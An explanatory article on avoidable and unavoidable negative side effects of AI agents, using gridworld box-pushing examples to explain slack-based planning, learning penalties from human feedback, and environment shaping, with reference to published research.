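# Avoidable and unavoidable side effects of AI agents, and when to change the environment instead of the agent

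## What makes a side effect unavoidable

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to complete a task someone has given it, such as a robot that pushes a box across a room or a program that edits code. While doing the task, it may also change things nobody asked it to change. Researchers call such a change a negative side effect if it is unwelcome. The agent can avoid some side effects by doing the task differently. A side effect is unavoidable when every way of doing the task in that environment causes it, and the only possible remedy is then to change the environment.

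Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, defined this difference formally. They concluded that an agent that learns better behaviour can eliminate only avoidable side effects, while a person who changes the environment can eliminate both kinds. How far this rule holds depends a good deal on what "unavoidable" means, and the formal meaning differs somewhat from the everyday one.

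### The agent and its model

The usual example of this problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, although its designer wanted it to "avoid side effects to the extent possible".

Most formal work on the subject describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards. In one of Saisubramanian and colleagues' box-pushing experiments, a state records the agent's grid coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. Each move takes one unit of time and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise, the agent slides to the right. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the optimal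 policy here gets the box to its goal soonest on average.

That model contains nothing about the floor. If a rug lies on the quickest route, the agent pushes the box over it and dirties it, which is not a mistake according to its model. A negative side effect is therefore an undesired effect of the agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones and is missing from its model. Designers can hardly prevent such gaps, because they do not know every room the agent will work in and some households mind a dirty rug more than others.

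### The definition

Call one possible run of the agent, a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, a trajectory, and write it ζ. Write E for the environment, which covers everything the agent acts in. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in E. For a run that crosses the rug N is 1, and for a run that goes round it N is 0. The agent itself may know nothing of N. Then:

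> A side effect is avoidable in E if some policy π completes the task with N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory ζ that π can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable in E.

A side effect is unavoidable when every policy that completes the task has at least one possible run that causes it. The side effect need not be certain, or even likely. One policy is enough to make it avoidable, provided that policy completes the task without causing the side effect on any possible run, including the unlucky ones.

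Without the condition that the policy completes the task, almost every side effect would count as avoidable, because the agent could avoid it by doing nothing. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, point out that a robot sent to turn off a switch can always keep the carpet clean by staying where it is. They therefore call a policy safe only if it also reaches the goal.

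### A grid of six cells

How easily the verdict flips is plain from a very small example.

```
S   R   G
.   .   .
```

The agent starts with a box in cell S and has to push it to G, one cell per move: up, down, left or right. Cell R has a rug on it, and the dots are bare floor. The direct route takes two moves and dirties the rug. Going down, right, right and up takes four moves and leaves it clean, so the stain is avoidable. Now change one thing or another:

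| Variant | Avoidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rug also covers the lower middle cell | No | Every way from left to right crosses the middle column |
| Same larger rug, but the goal is the lower left cell | Yes | The box never has to leave the left column |
| Original rug, with a limit of three moves | No | Only the direct route is short enough |
| Original rug, but the agent cannot push downwards | No | The only way out of S leads onto the rug |
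| Larger rug, but the agent can lift the box over one cell | Yes | The box crosses without touching the rug |
| Original rug, but any move may slide the box one cell to the right instead, with probability 0.1 | No | The push down out of S ends on the rug one time in ten |

The examples all involve staining a rug, but they differ in the task (its goal or time limit), the environment (how far the rug extends, whether the floor is slippery) and the list of available actions. We can call a side effect unavoidable only after specifying all three.

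*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives a self-driving car as its example of unavoidable harm, since the car will splash if every road to the destination has puddles. The same three researchers' 2022 paper includes a simulated driving task that also has puddles, but it reports that the task has no unavoidable side effects. The simulated car can drive slowly, at a cost of two per move instead of one, and it does not splash at low speed. The 2021 example therefore holds only for a car without this option, or for a trip that leaves no time to use it.

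### Why a side effect can survive every policy

The reasons fall into a handful of types.

- Every route crosses the harm. The larger rug is such a case. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ran experiments in a small test world of the same kind, taken from an existing suite called AI Safety Gridworlds, in which a box blocks the way and the agent cannot reach its goal without shifting it.
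- The harm is part of the goal, like the broken eggs in an omelette. (By the strict definition this is an intended effect and no side effect, but a crude detector of changes will flag it all the same.)
- The action set is too coarse. A car with a single speed has no gentle way through a puddle.
- Chance cannot be excluded. The 2021 article mentions a robot that slips now and then while pushing a box and scratches the wall in a fifth of those slips. If its only route runs along the wall, careful planning can reduce the number of risky moves but cannot bring the risk to zero.
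- Other agents contribute. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that are harmless one at a time but block a narrow corridor for people when several of them carry large shelves through it together. If a robot's neighbours use the corridor all day and its own job needs the corridor as well, none of its own policies keeps the way clear. A joint plan under which the robots take turns might.

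If an agent's action set is so coarse that no sequence of its existing actions avoids a side effect, the side effect becomes avoidable only when the agent gets a new basic action, such as lifting. Learning a new skill is not enough, because skills in this sense are sequences of actions the agent already has. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest in the 2021 article that an agent might learn to push a box without scratching walls or dirtying rugs, and then use that skill in many rooms. Such a skill can help the agent find a clean policy sooner when one exists.

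Ignorance does not by itself make a side effect unavoidable, because the definition depends on whether a clean policy exists, not on whether the agent will find it. In one version of the driving experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent learn from its speed alone, with no information about puddles or pedestrians. It learned badly, although it could have driven slowly the whole time. The distinction is less clear when the agent needs the missing information to act at all. If somebody moves the rug every morning and the agent records only its own coordinates, a clean route exists each day, but no fixed rule from coordinates to moves will produce it every day. For that agent, the stain may be unavoidable.

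### Tiny risks and expensive detours

The definition sets no threshold for probability. If every policy that completes a task carries a one-in-a-billion risk of harm, that harm is unavoidable, just like a stain that happens on every run. In the last variant of the grid, the direct route dirties the rug every time and the detour does so one time in ten. The rug's owner would care about this difference, but the label "unavoidable" doesn't reflect it. Saisubramanian and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by considering only deterministic side effects, which always occur when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state. The problem returns when moves can slip, because the agent can then land in the wrong state by accident.

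Work on safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards while keeping to safety limits, usually handles small risks with a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a safety requirement. One, the joint chance constraint, caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in a run:

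P(the agent enters an unsafe state at some step) ≤ ξ

Others require the agent to stay within its limits with probability 1, as the 2022 definition of avoidability does. The tolerant version is currently used on real machines. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, converts a permitted failure probability δ into a running total. Over a run of T + 1 steps, each step in an unsafe state adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the total, and each step in a safe state subtracts δ/(T + 1). If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. With δ at 1 percent and a run of 100 steps, a safe step subtracts 0.0001 and an unsafe step adds 0.9999. The method is conservative, since a policy can meet the probability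 limit and still have an expected total above zero, for instance if its rare failures last for many steps.

The definition of avoidability could use the same threshold. A side effect would be avoidable up to δ if some policy completes the task and causes the harm with probability at most δ. On the slippery grid, the stain would then be avoidable at a tolerance of 10 percent and unavoidable at any stricter one. This seems closer to what people mean by "avoidable", but it requires them to agree on a value for δ.

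A planner also needs a way to choose among policies when all of them carry risk. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, addressed this question earlier for dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. They call dead ends avoidable if at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the start. If no policy is, they offer two criteria. When failure carries a finite penalty, the agent minimises expected cost with that penalty included. A traveller late for a concert, for example, may sensibly risk a cheap connecting flight instead of hiring a jet, because missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket. When no finite penalty is large enough, as for climbers on Everest, the agent first maximises its chance of success and uses cost only to break ties. Under either criterion, the box-pushing agent would take the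 detour on the slippery grid, provided the rug is worth more than a few moves.

The definition also ignores effort. A side effect counts as avoidable if any policy that completes the task avoids it, however slow that policy is. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes ten times as long to deliver a box if it keeps off the rug, and note that the user may prefer some dirt. The harm is avoidable by definition, but it will still happen unless the slack, the most task performance the user will give up to reduce side effects, is large enough to allow the detour. A deadline, however, is part of the task, so a detour that misses it does not complete the task, and the same dirt becomes unavoidable. Whether a side effect counts as avoidable can therefore depend on whether the user sets a firm time limit or only states a preference for speed.

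### Avoidability among seven properties

In their 2021 article Saisubramanian and colleagues list avoidability as one of seven properties by which side effects differ.

| Property | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing a pedestrian; missing a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall that fresh paint covers; a broken vase |
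| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Puddles on some roads; puddles on all of them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A dirty rug is common where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A scratch in only a fifth of slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may detect a scratch without any sign that it is unwelcome |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Most research concerns harm that leaves the task possible |

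Severity and reversibility describe the damage itself. A broken vase is just as broken whatever the robot was trying to do. Avoidability describes how the damage relates to a task, and it depends partly on some of the other properties in the table. Probabilistic harm is harder to rule out on every possible run, so it more readily counts as unavoidable. Harm that prevents the task is avoidable if any policy is certain to complete the task, because such a policy can never cause that harm. The dead ends of Kolobov and colleagues are harms of this kind. The hard questions about avoidability mostly concern harm that leaves the task unaffected, because success at the task then doesn't show whether anything went wrong.

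It is not entirely clear how many existing methods can handle unavoidable side effects. The 2021 article compares ten methods and marks only two as limited to avoidable side effects, and the other eight as indifferent to whether side effects are avoidable. A year later, the same researchers wrote that the existing approaches they reviewed, most of them from the same list, target avoidable side effects. Both descriptions are probably fair, since a method can run on an unavoidable case without having been designed to do well there.

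### Policy, environment, or neither

Under the 2022 rule, whether a side effect is unavoidable does not depend on whether changing the environment would remove it. Saisubramanian and colleagues count a side effect as unavoidable "with respect to the original, unmodified environment", so it has to be judged again if the environment changes. In the grid, the agent cannot avoid staining the larger rug, but no policy can stain it once it is rolled up. If the rug is instead a fitted carpet in a rented flat, the tenant may have no right to remove it, and the stain remains unavoidable. Changing the environment can also prevent avoidable side effects. The small rug in the original grid could be put in a cupboard, even though the agent could have spared it by taking a detour.

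That gives three outcomes. In the first, a better policy removes the harm, whether or not somebody could also have changed the environment. In the second, no policy removes the harm in the environment as it stands, but environment shaping does. Environment shaping means making small changes to the surroundings so that the agent's behaviour causes less harm. In the third, the harm remains under every available policy and every available change, and is called a residual side effect. Availability matters for these changes as much as for the agent's actions, since a landlord could take up a carpet that a tenant cannot.

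Preventing an unavoidable side effect may require changing both the environment and the agent's policy. Suppose someone rolls back the lower half of the larger rug. The stain is now avoidable because a clean route exists, but the shortest route still crosses the upper half. An agent that hasn't learned to avoid rugs will take the shortest route, so it still has to learn the detour.

Residual harm is also the reason to read the word "can" in the 2022 rule carefully. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their shaping procedure may leave more harm than the user will tolerate, either because no change on the list is sufficient or because the sufficient ones have drawbacks that outweigh the harm they prevent. Someone must then decide whether the agent should continue the task. It can follow the least damaging policy, which on the slippery grid cuts the risk to the rug from certainty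 to one in ten, and a user who understands that the remaining risk is unavoidable may accept it. The robot that Zhang and colleagues designed instead stops once it has established that no safe policy exists, and tells the person so.

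## A rug on part of the floor: learning to go round it

When a rug covers only part of a floor, a robot pushing a box across the room can usually keep the rug clean by taking a longer route. Learning from feedback can supply the penalty for a dirty rug that the robot's model lacks. Take a room two cells deep and seven cells wide:

```
S  .  .  R  .  .  G
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The robot starts with the box in S and has to push it to G, with a penalty of 1 per move. The straight route takes six moves and crosses the rug at R. The shortest route that avoids the rug goes down to the lower row, past the rug and back up, which takes eight moves.

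### Collect, fit, replan

The method Saisubramanian and colleagues tested in 2022 has three steps. First, the agent collects data on which actions incur a penalty, either from a person or by trying actions itself. Second, it fits a statistical model that predicts the penalty in situations it has no data on. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box task, the forest has two inputs, whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, so what the robot learns on one patch of rug applies to every other patch. Third, the agent plans again with two reward functions, the original one for the task and the learned penalty for side effects. The states, actions, transition probabilities and task reward stay the same, so the update cannot damage the part of the model used to deliver the box.

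The planner ranks the two rewards lexicographically: it optimises the task first and uses side effects only to choose among the policies that are left. Adding the two rewards together with weights would require somebody to set an exchange rate between minutes of delivery time and the cost of cleaning a rug. Under a strict ranking, however, the robot would not take even one extra move to spare the rug. In the grid above, only the straight route is optimal for the task, and it goes over the rug. The slack δ, the most task performance the user will give up, allows the planner to consider other policies.

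Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, worked out this kind of planning for cars that drive themselves on some roads and need a human driver on the rest. The planner first solves the task alone. That gives it a value Q₁(s, a) for each state and action, the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for the task. It then strikes out every action that falls too far short of the best one:

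A₂(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η }, where η = (1 − γ)δ

Here a′ ranges over all the actions in s, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the planner multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. From the remaining actions, the planner picks those with the lowest expected penalty for side effects. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total loss within δ even if the agent uses its whole allowance at every step. Its losses would then be η, γη, γ²η and so on, which add up to η/(1 − γ) = δ.

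Putting the task first is reasonable when the side effect is a dirty rug but a poor idea when it is dangerous, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say safety-critical side effects may need a different order. Wray and colleagues had already allowed the order to vary between states. In their example, a car puts roads it can drive by itself first, with no slack, when the driver is tired, and puts travel time first when the driver is alert. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, address the same problem for agents that pass through several contexts during one job, each with its own order of objectives and possibly its own rewards.

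### Six moves or eight

How much slack does the clean route need? The 2022 paper gives a short algorithm for this:

1. Solve the task while ignoring side effects, and note the expected reward from the start.
2. Disable every action that causes the side effect.
3. Solve the task again. If it no longer has a solution, return δ = ∞.
4. Otherwise, return the absolute difference between the two expected rewards.

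In the grid, the first solution has a value of −6 and the second −8, so the route around the rug needs a slack of 2. If the rug also covered the cell below R, disabling the harmful actions would cut the room in two, and the algorithm would return infinity, meaning that the side effect is unavoidable. The user has to choose a slack by hand in that case, or when the answer is finite but more than they will accept.

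The algorithm finds how much slack the agent needs to avoid all harm, but it doesn't assess whether that much slack is sensible. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs a slack of half the task's optimal value to avoid all harm, but would incur an expected penalty of only three with a slack of a quarter. Many users would prefer the smaller slack. An agent given the larger slack will still use it, however small the reduction in harm.

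There is also a mismatch between this algorithm and the rule that restricts actions. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.95, the discount factor in the 2022 experiments, each state gets an allowance of η = 0.1. The detour's extra cost doesn't come in small instalments, though. When the robot steps down from the top row it commits itself to two extra moves, one down and one back up, and every later move on the detour is as good as any other. So the rule strikes out the step down in every cell before the rug, and the robot pushes the box over the rug although it has exactly the slack that the detour requires. (Discounting the moves as well brings the slack down to 1.43 and the allowance to 0.07, while the cheapest step down costs 1.43. The result is the same.)

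Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that can be relaxed in practice. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) are more critical in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. They argue that rationing slack state by state rules out too many actions and can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead treat slack as a single budget for the whole run, allowing any policy whose expected cost from the start exceeds the optimum by at most δ. A slack of 2 therefore allows the eight-move route. Randomising can also help under this definition. With a slack of 1, a robot that cannot randomise has to cross the rug, because no route takes seven moves. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two routes averages seven moves and dirties the rug half the time.

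Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, demonstrated the problem on two tiny floors, one of them four cells long and one cell wide. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box in a sheet, at a cost of 5, equal to its slack. With their discount factor of 0.99, the older rule gives each state an allowance of only 0.05, so the robot never wrapped the box, even when the researchers gave it a perfect model of the side effect. A planner that could use the whole slack in a single state wrapped the box and kept the rug clean.

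### Some learning has to come before the diagnosis

The second step of the slack algorithm requires a list of harmful actions. The proof that the algorithm finds the minimum slack assumes that the function N, which gives the probability of the side effect, is already known. A new robot has no list of harmful actions, so it would disable no actions, solve the same problem twice and report a slack of zero. It would then push the box over the rug.

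The test for whether learning can help therefore works only after the robot has learned something from feedback, and mistakes in what it has learned can make the result wrong. Suppose the robot has wrongly marked the clean cell below the rug as harmful. The algorithm disables both that cell and the rug cell, which leaves no way across, so it returns infinity. The user may then move furniture when a two-move detour would have solved the problem.

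Saisubramanian and colleagues compared five main sources of feedback:

| Source | What happens | What the agent records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person states the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action in a randomly chosen state | That penalty | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions; a strict judge rejects all harm, a lenient one only severe harm | Zero, or one fixed penalty | Strict approval hides differences in severity; lenient approval hides mild harm |
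| Corrections | A person watches the robot, stops it before a bad action and names a better one | Every other action in that state is bad | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | A person does the whole task a few times | Any action of its own that differs from the person's is bad | No data on places the person avoided |
| Exploration | The agent tries random actions with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 | The penalty it receives | Unsafe in some real settings; in a simulator, a designer still has to set the penalties |

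Demonstrations can mislead the robot. Suppose a person demonstrates the clean route in the grid above and moves down immediately from S. The robot's own policy was to push right at S, so it records that pushing right there is harmful, although the floor is bare. The demonstrator also never steps on the rug, so the robot gets no data from the one cell that matters. Corrections can also make harmless actions look harmful, because a state may have several acceptable actions and the person names only one. But corrections come from the robot's own route, where the harm happens.

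### What the experiments found

The main tests used five versions of the box task on a 15-by-15 grid, each with the box and the delicate surfaces in different places. Pushing the box over one kind of surface carried a penalty of 10 (severe), over another 5 (mild), and over the rest none. A second set of five grids had a car and puddles. Each result is an average over 100 rounds of planning and execution. The researchers compared the learners with an agent given every penalty in advance and with one that learned nothing.

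Corrections needed the fewest samples, because each one tells the robot what to do instead at a point where it was about to cause harm. Random queries and strict approval also greatly reduced the penalty with 500 samples. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because with two inputs and three kinds of surface, the forest has only six combinations to learn. Lenient approval did worse, since the agent never learned about mild harm. With demonstrations, more samples did not always reduce the penalty, because the robot saw too few examples of bad actions and the demonstrated route sometimes exceeded the allowed slack. Demonstrations still did better than no feedback.

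All three levels of exploration worked about equally well within a reasonable number of episodes. This is a little surprising, because exploring agents covered less of the grid than any of the others. They mostly stayed near their original route, but that is where a robot trying to finish its task most needs to know about side effects.

The researchers also varied the slack between 40 and 100 percent of the value their algorithm returned. The penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task hardly changed. Clean policies added little to the task cost on these grids, where the algorithm's slack was typically within 15 percent of the expected cost. The detour in the seven-cell room above adds a third to the cost.

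These results are hard to reconcile with the rule that rejects a two-move detour, and later tests of the same method gave conflicting results. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, reran it with strict approval on box tasks where all harm was avoidable. The average penalty was 0.76 per run, equivalent to one mild stain in every six or seven runs. Their own method, which trains a neural network policy and raises the weight on side effects until the policy stays within a limit, reduced this to 0.30 and delivered the box at a lower average cost, 26.8 instead of 30.4. Srivastava and colleagues, however, found that the older method dirtied the rug in about 97 percent of runs on their 15 by 15 grid, even with perfect knowledge and a slack of 25 percent.

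The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in how the robot gives up reward to avoid harm. An open grid often has several equally short routes, and a robot can switch between them without losing any reward. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, the robot could wrap the box for a single penalty of 5, and a discount factor of 0.99 cuts each state's share of the slack to a fifth of what 0.95 would give. Their planner found no clean plan with a slack of 15 percent but avoided all harm with 20 percent, so clean behaviour did require giving up some reward there. The method's record on avoidable harm thus seems to depend on whether the robot can go round in small steps or has to take the whole penalty at once. A planner with a single slack limit for the whole run doesn't have this weakness.

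The more recent *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) combines several kinds of feedback. Its agent chooses where to ask for feedback and in what form. It groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. To pick a format, it weighs how informative that format has been, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort an answer takes. Among single formats, corrections again needed the least feedback, and demonstrations were weaker. Combinations often did better, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked best before corrections in a pushing task where the robot could avoid all harm by wrapping the box, and after corrections in a task with vases and unavoidable harm.

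In the pushing task, the agent that mixed formats finished at an average cost of 46.2, compared with 39.8 for an agent that ignored side effects and 44.6 for one with full knowledge. It also replaced the lexicographic ranking with an equally weighted sum of the task cost and the learned penalty. On that scale a mild stain is worth five moves, so the robot in the seven-cell room would take its detour without any slack. However, someone has to accept that exchange rate between stains and moves.

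In the tests with explicit feedback, a program stood in for the person and always answered accurately and immediately, which real people don't. In their 2021 overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues list delay, bias and the effort of giving feedback among the main obstacles to using such methods outside the laboratory. The ranking of feedback formats is therefore best read as a measure of how much information each carries. Corrections rank first partly because the tests left out the fatigue a real person would feel from watching the agent.

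### When the model leaves out the floor

All the successes above depend on the robot receiving the surface type as an input. A designer who thinks only about delivering boxes has no reason to include it. An early version of the method, in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), explicitly assumes that the side effect correlates with features already in the agent's model.

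In 2022 the same researchers trained the penalty model without the surface type, so its only input was whether the robot was pushing the box. The room and the clean routes were unchanged, but the robot was worse at avoiding harm under every kind of feedback they plotted. The driving experiment gave the same result when the car's speed was the only input.

The seven-cell room shows why more feedback doesn't solve the problem. Suppose pushing the box on the rug carries a penalty of 10, and the robot asks about pushing in each of the fourteen cells once. It gets the answer 10 once and 0 thirteen times, but all fourteen situations look the same to it, so the best it can do is predict the average, about 0.7 for every push. More questions would only make it more certain of that average. It then expects a penalty of 4.3 on the straight route, which has six pushes, and 5.7 on the detour, which has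 eight. It has learned that pushing is bad, so it prefers the shortest route, which goes over the rug.

The stain is still avoidable, because the rug stays where it is and a fixed rule from coordinates to moves would take the box round it every time. But this learner can't find that rule from its feedback. A side effect is learnable only if the agent's inputs and feedback are enough for it to identify a harmless policy, so an avoidable side effect may not be learnable.

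A second experiment in the 2022 paper supports the same conclusion. The robot's model contained its coordinates and whether it was pushing the box, but nothing about rugs. After 500 pieces of feedback, the robot still did not reduce the harm, even on floors where the harm was avoidable. However, the slack was also zero, which ruled out any plan that avoided the harm but took longer. The earlier experiment is better evidence because the missing inputs were its only change.

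The designer could let the penalty model use the coordinates, but the robot would then memorise where this particular rug lies and would have to relearn this in the next room or whenever somebody moved the rug. Adding the surface type is a better fix if the robot has a sensor that can detect it, but a larger model makes planning slower, and changing the model of a deployed robot means testing it again. A robot that lacks the right input looks much like one facing unavoidable harm, because both keep dirtying the rug however much feedback they get. A person can tell the two apart by looking for a clean route on a map of the room that shows the rug.

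### Harm that builds up over a run

The 2022 method attaches each penalty to a single action in a single state, but some harm also depends on what the agent did earlier. A household might overlook a smudge at the corner of a rug but object strongly to a rug that is dirty all over, so the harm from each push depends on how much of the rug the box has already crossed. Researchers call such side effects non-Markovian because the current state and action don't fully determine them. An agent could add a record of the past to its state, but this can make the original task too large to solve.

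Srivastava and colleagues instead gave the agent a small separate memory. In their box task, the harm was mild if the robot had dirtied up to 25 percent of the rug by the end of the run and severe if it had dirtied more. The memory is a finite state controller, which moves between a handful of nodes during the run and outputs none, mild or severe at the end. The agent learns the controller from complete runs that someone has labelled with one of these three outcomes. It then plans over pairs of room state and controller node, with limits on how often each kind of harm may occur and on the total loss in task performance.

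Trained on 75 labelled runs, an eight-node controller classified 91 percent of 305 new runs correctly. The original policy caused severe harm in 95 percent of simulated runs. The new planner caused none with a slack of 20 or 25 percent, but at 15 percent it found no plan because its limits were hard. A lexicographic planner with the same slack would have returned the least harmful policy it could find, which the user may or may not want.

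Low and colleagues extended the idea to continuous spaces by replacing the controller with a recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step. In one of their tasks, an agent could spend one time step in a dirty zone without harm. Two or three steps counted as mild harm and four or more as severe, and the researchers wanted at least 95 percent of runs to avoid both. An agent that pursued only its task missed this target nearly every time, while theirs found a way round the zone and almost always met it. The network needed close to 200,000 labelled runs to reach about 99 percent accuracy. The researchers could produce that many labels because they had written the rule for harm themselves. A household could not, and the 75 runs that sufficed for the eight-node controller are closer to what people might tolerate.

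Both methods give the agent a memory but no new sensor. The controller can track how much rug the box has crossed only because the robot's state in that experiment includes the surface type and someone supplied a translation from raw states into terms such as "on the rug".

When labels cover only whole runs, the agent also has to work out which part of the run did the damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) uses labels for shorter stretches as well, and counts a run as safe only if every stretch within it is safe. This works for a rug, because a rug dirtied in one stretch stays dirty as the robot carries on. It works less well for a limit on the share of a run spent doing something unwelcome, because a short stretch can exceed the limit even when the whole run does not.

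## A rug on the whole floor: changing the room

If a rug covers the whole floor, the box-pushing robot can't deliver the box without dirtying the rug. The robot can still learn from feedback that dirty rugs are unwelcome, but how much this helps depends on whether some routes do less damage than others.

### What learning can still do

Suppose two rugs between them block the seven-cell room:

```
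S  .  .  W  .  .  G
.  .  .  J  .  .  .
```

W is a white wool rug and J is a jute mat. Pushing the box carries a penalty of 10 on wool and 5 on jute, the values for severe and mild harm in the 2022 experiments. The straight route takes six moves and causes harm of 10, while the route through the lower row takes eight moves and causes harm of 5. A robot that has learned both penalties and is allowed two extra moves over the whole run takes the lower route, which halves the harm, and no policy does less harm than that.

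If we replace both rugs with jute over all fourteen cells, the straight route takes six pushes and causes harm of 30. Any longer route takes more pushes and so causes more harm. Even if the robot learns the penalty perfectly, it will still do exactly what it did before.

Write h(π) for the expected penalty under a policy π, and π₀ for the robot's original policy. Then:

harm that learning can remove = h(π₀) − min h(π)

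harm that remains = min h(π)

The minimum is over all policies that complete the task within the slack. When a side effect is unavoidable, this minimum is above zero no matter how large the slack is. Learning can remove half of the harm in the room with two rugs, but none on the jute floor.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, tested this on box-pushing floors where every path to the goal caused some harm. The slack algorithm gives no finite value on such floors, so they set the slack by hand at 15 percent of the expected task cost, a figure they took from floors with avoidable harm. That allows three extra moves on a twenty-move route but none in the seven-cell room. They compared the results with those of an agent that knew every penalty and chose the least harmful action, which is the best any learner could do.

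Most kinds of feedback worked about as well as they had on floors with a clean route. Exploration did about as well as random queries. Demonstrations had been weak where harm was avoidable, but here they roughly matched the other formats, probably because the person also had to cross the rug and so gave the robot data about rugs. The 2020 paper reports similar results for the driving task, but the 2022 version leaves them out because that task has no unavoidable harm.

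Strict approval did worse because a strict judge rejects pushes over wool and jute alike, so the robot records a penalty of 10 for both. In the room with two rugs, it then has no reason to take extra moves to use the lower route. It may even prefer the more harmful of two routes. If one crosses two cells of wool and the other three of jute, the true penalties are 20 and 15, but the robot counts 20 and 30. This matters less where a clean route exists, because a robot that avoids every rejected action then causes neither kind of harm.

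The newer method by Anand and Saisubramanian includes a format that fixes this by having the person also state whether a rejected action does mild or severe harm. Corrections have a subtler problem when every action in a state does harm. The person names the least harmful one, and the robot records it as acceptable, with a penalty of zero. This is enough to steer the robot from wool to jute, but the robot's model may now contain a harmless route that doesn't exist, and the slack algorithm could return a finite number for harm that is unavoidable. Asking the person to grade the rejected action doesn't help, since the error is in the action the person recommends. Rankings can mislead the robot even more, because when both actions on offer are unsafe, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot marks it as acceptable.

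These results explain two statements in the 2022 paper that seem to conflict. Saisubramanian and colleagues first conclude that their learning method effectively mitigates both avoidable and unavoidable harm. A few pages later, they cite the same graph and write that a new policy "may not considerably mitigate" unavoidable harm. Both statements are true, but they describe different floors. The first compares the learner with a robot that has learned nothing, on floors where some surfaces are worse than others. The second uses the example of a rug over the entire floor, where every route is equally dirty per move, so there is no cleaner surface for the robot to learn to prefer. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) makes a stronger claim, that learning from feedback "does not mitigate the impacts" of unavoidable side effects. The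 2020 results show that this goes too far as a general rule, although learning cannot bring unavoidable harm to zero on any floor.

### How environment shaping works

The alternative is to change the agent's environment. People already do this to make robots work better. Amazon, for example, rearranged its warehouses, covered skylights to reduce glare and turned air-conditioning units to blow sideways. Environment shaping makes similarly modest changes to reduce side effects.

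The procedure involves an agent and an environment designer, who is usually the user. The agent plans its task as before and has no information about side effects. The designer knows which effects are unwelcome and has a list of possible changes, such as rolling up the rug or moving a table. Neither has access to the other's model. They share only a few sample runs of the agent and a file that describes the room, such as a map. The designer may not alter the agent's start or goal, since that would change the task.

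Each change has a utility, which is the harm it removes minus what it costs:

U(ω) = H(π, E) − H(π, E_ω) − C(ω)

Here ω is the change, E is the original room, E_ω is the room after the change, H is the penalty for side effects when the agent follows policy π, and C is the cost of making the change. Doing nothing is always an option, with zero cost and zero utility. As in learning, the agent has a slack, which limits how much worse it may do its task in the new room than in the original one. The designer has a tolerance, which is the most harm they will accept.

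The loop then runs as follows:

1. The agent plans its task in the original room and gives the designer some sample runs from start to goal.
2. The designer reconstructs the agent's policy by noting which action it took in each state, and estimates the harm. If this is the least harm so far, the designer records the room as the best one yet.
3. If the harm is within the tolerance, the loop stops.
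4. Otherwise the designer calculates the utility of every change still on the list, assuming that the agent's policy will stay the same, and picks the highest. If doing nothing scores highest, the loop stops.
5. The designer crosses the chosen change off the list and applies it provisionally to the original room. The agent replans and returns new sample runs. If it can no longer finish the task within its slack, it returns none, and the designer undoes the change.
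6. The loop goes back to step 2, or stops if the list is empty. The result is the best room on record.

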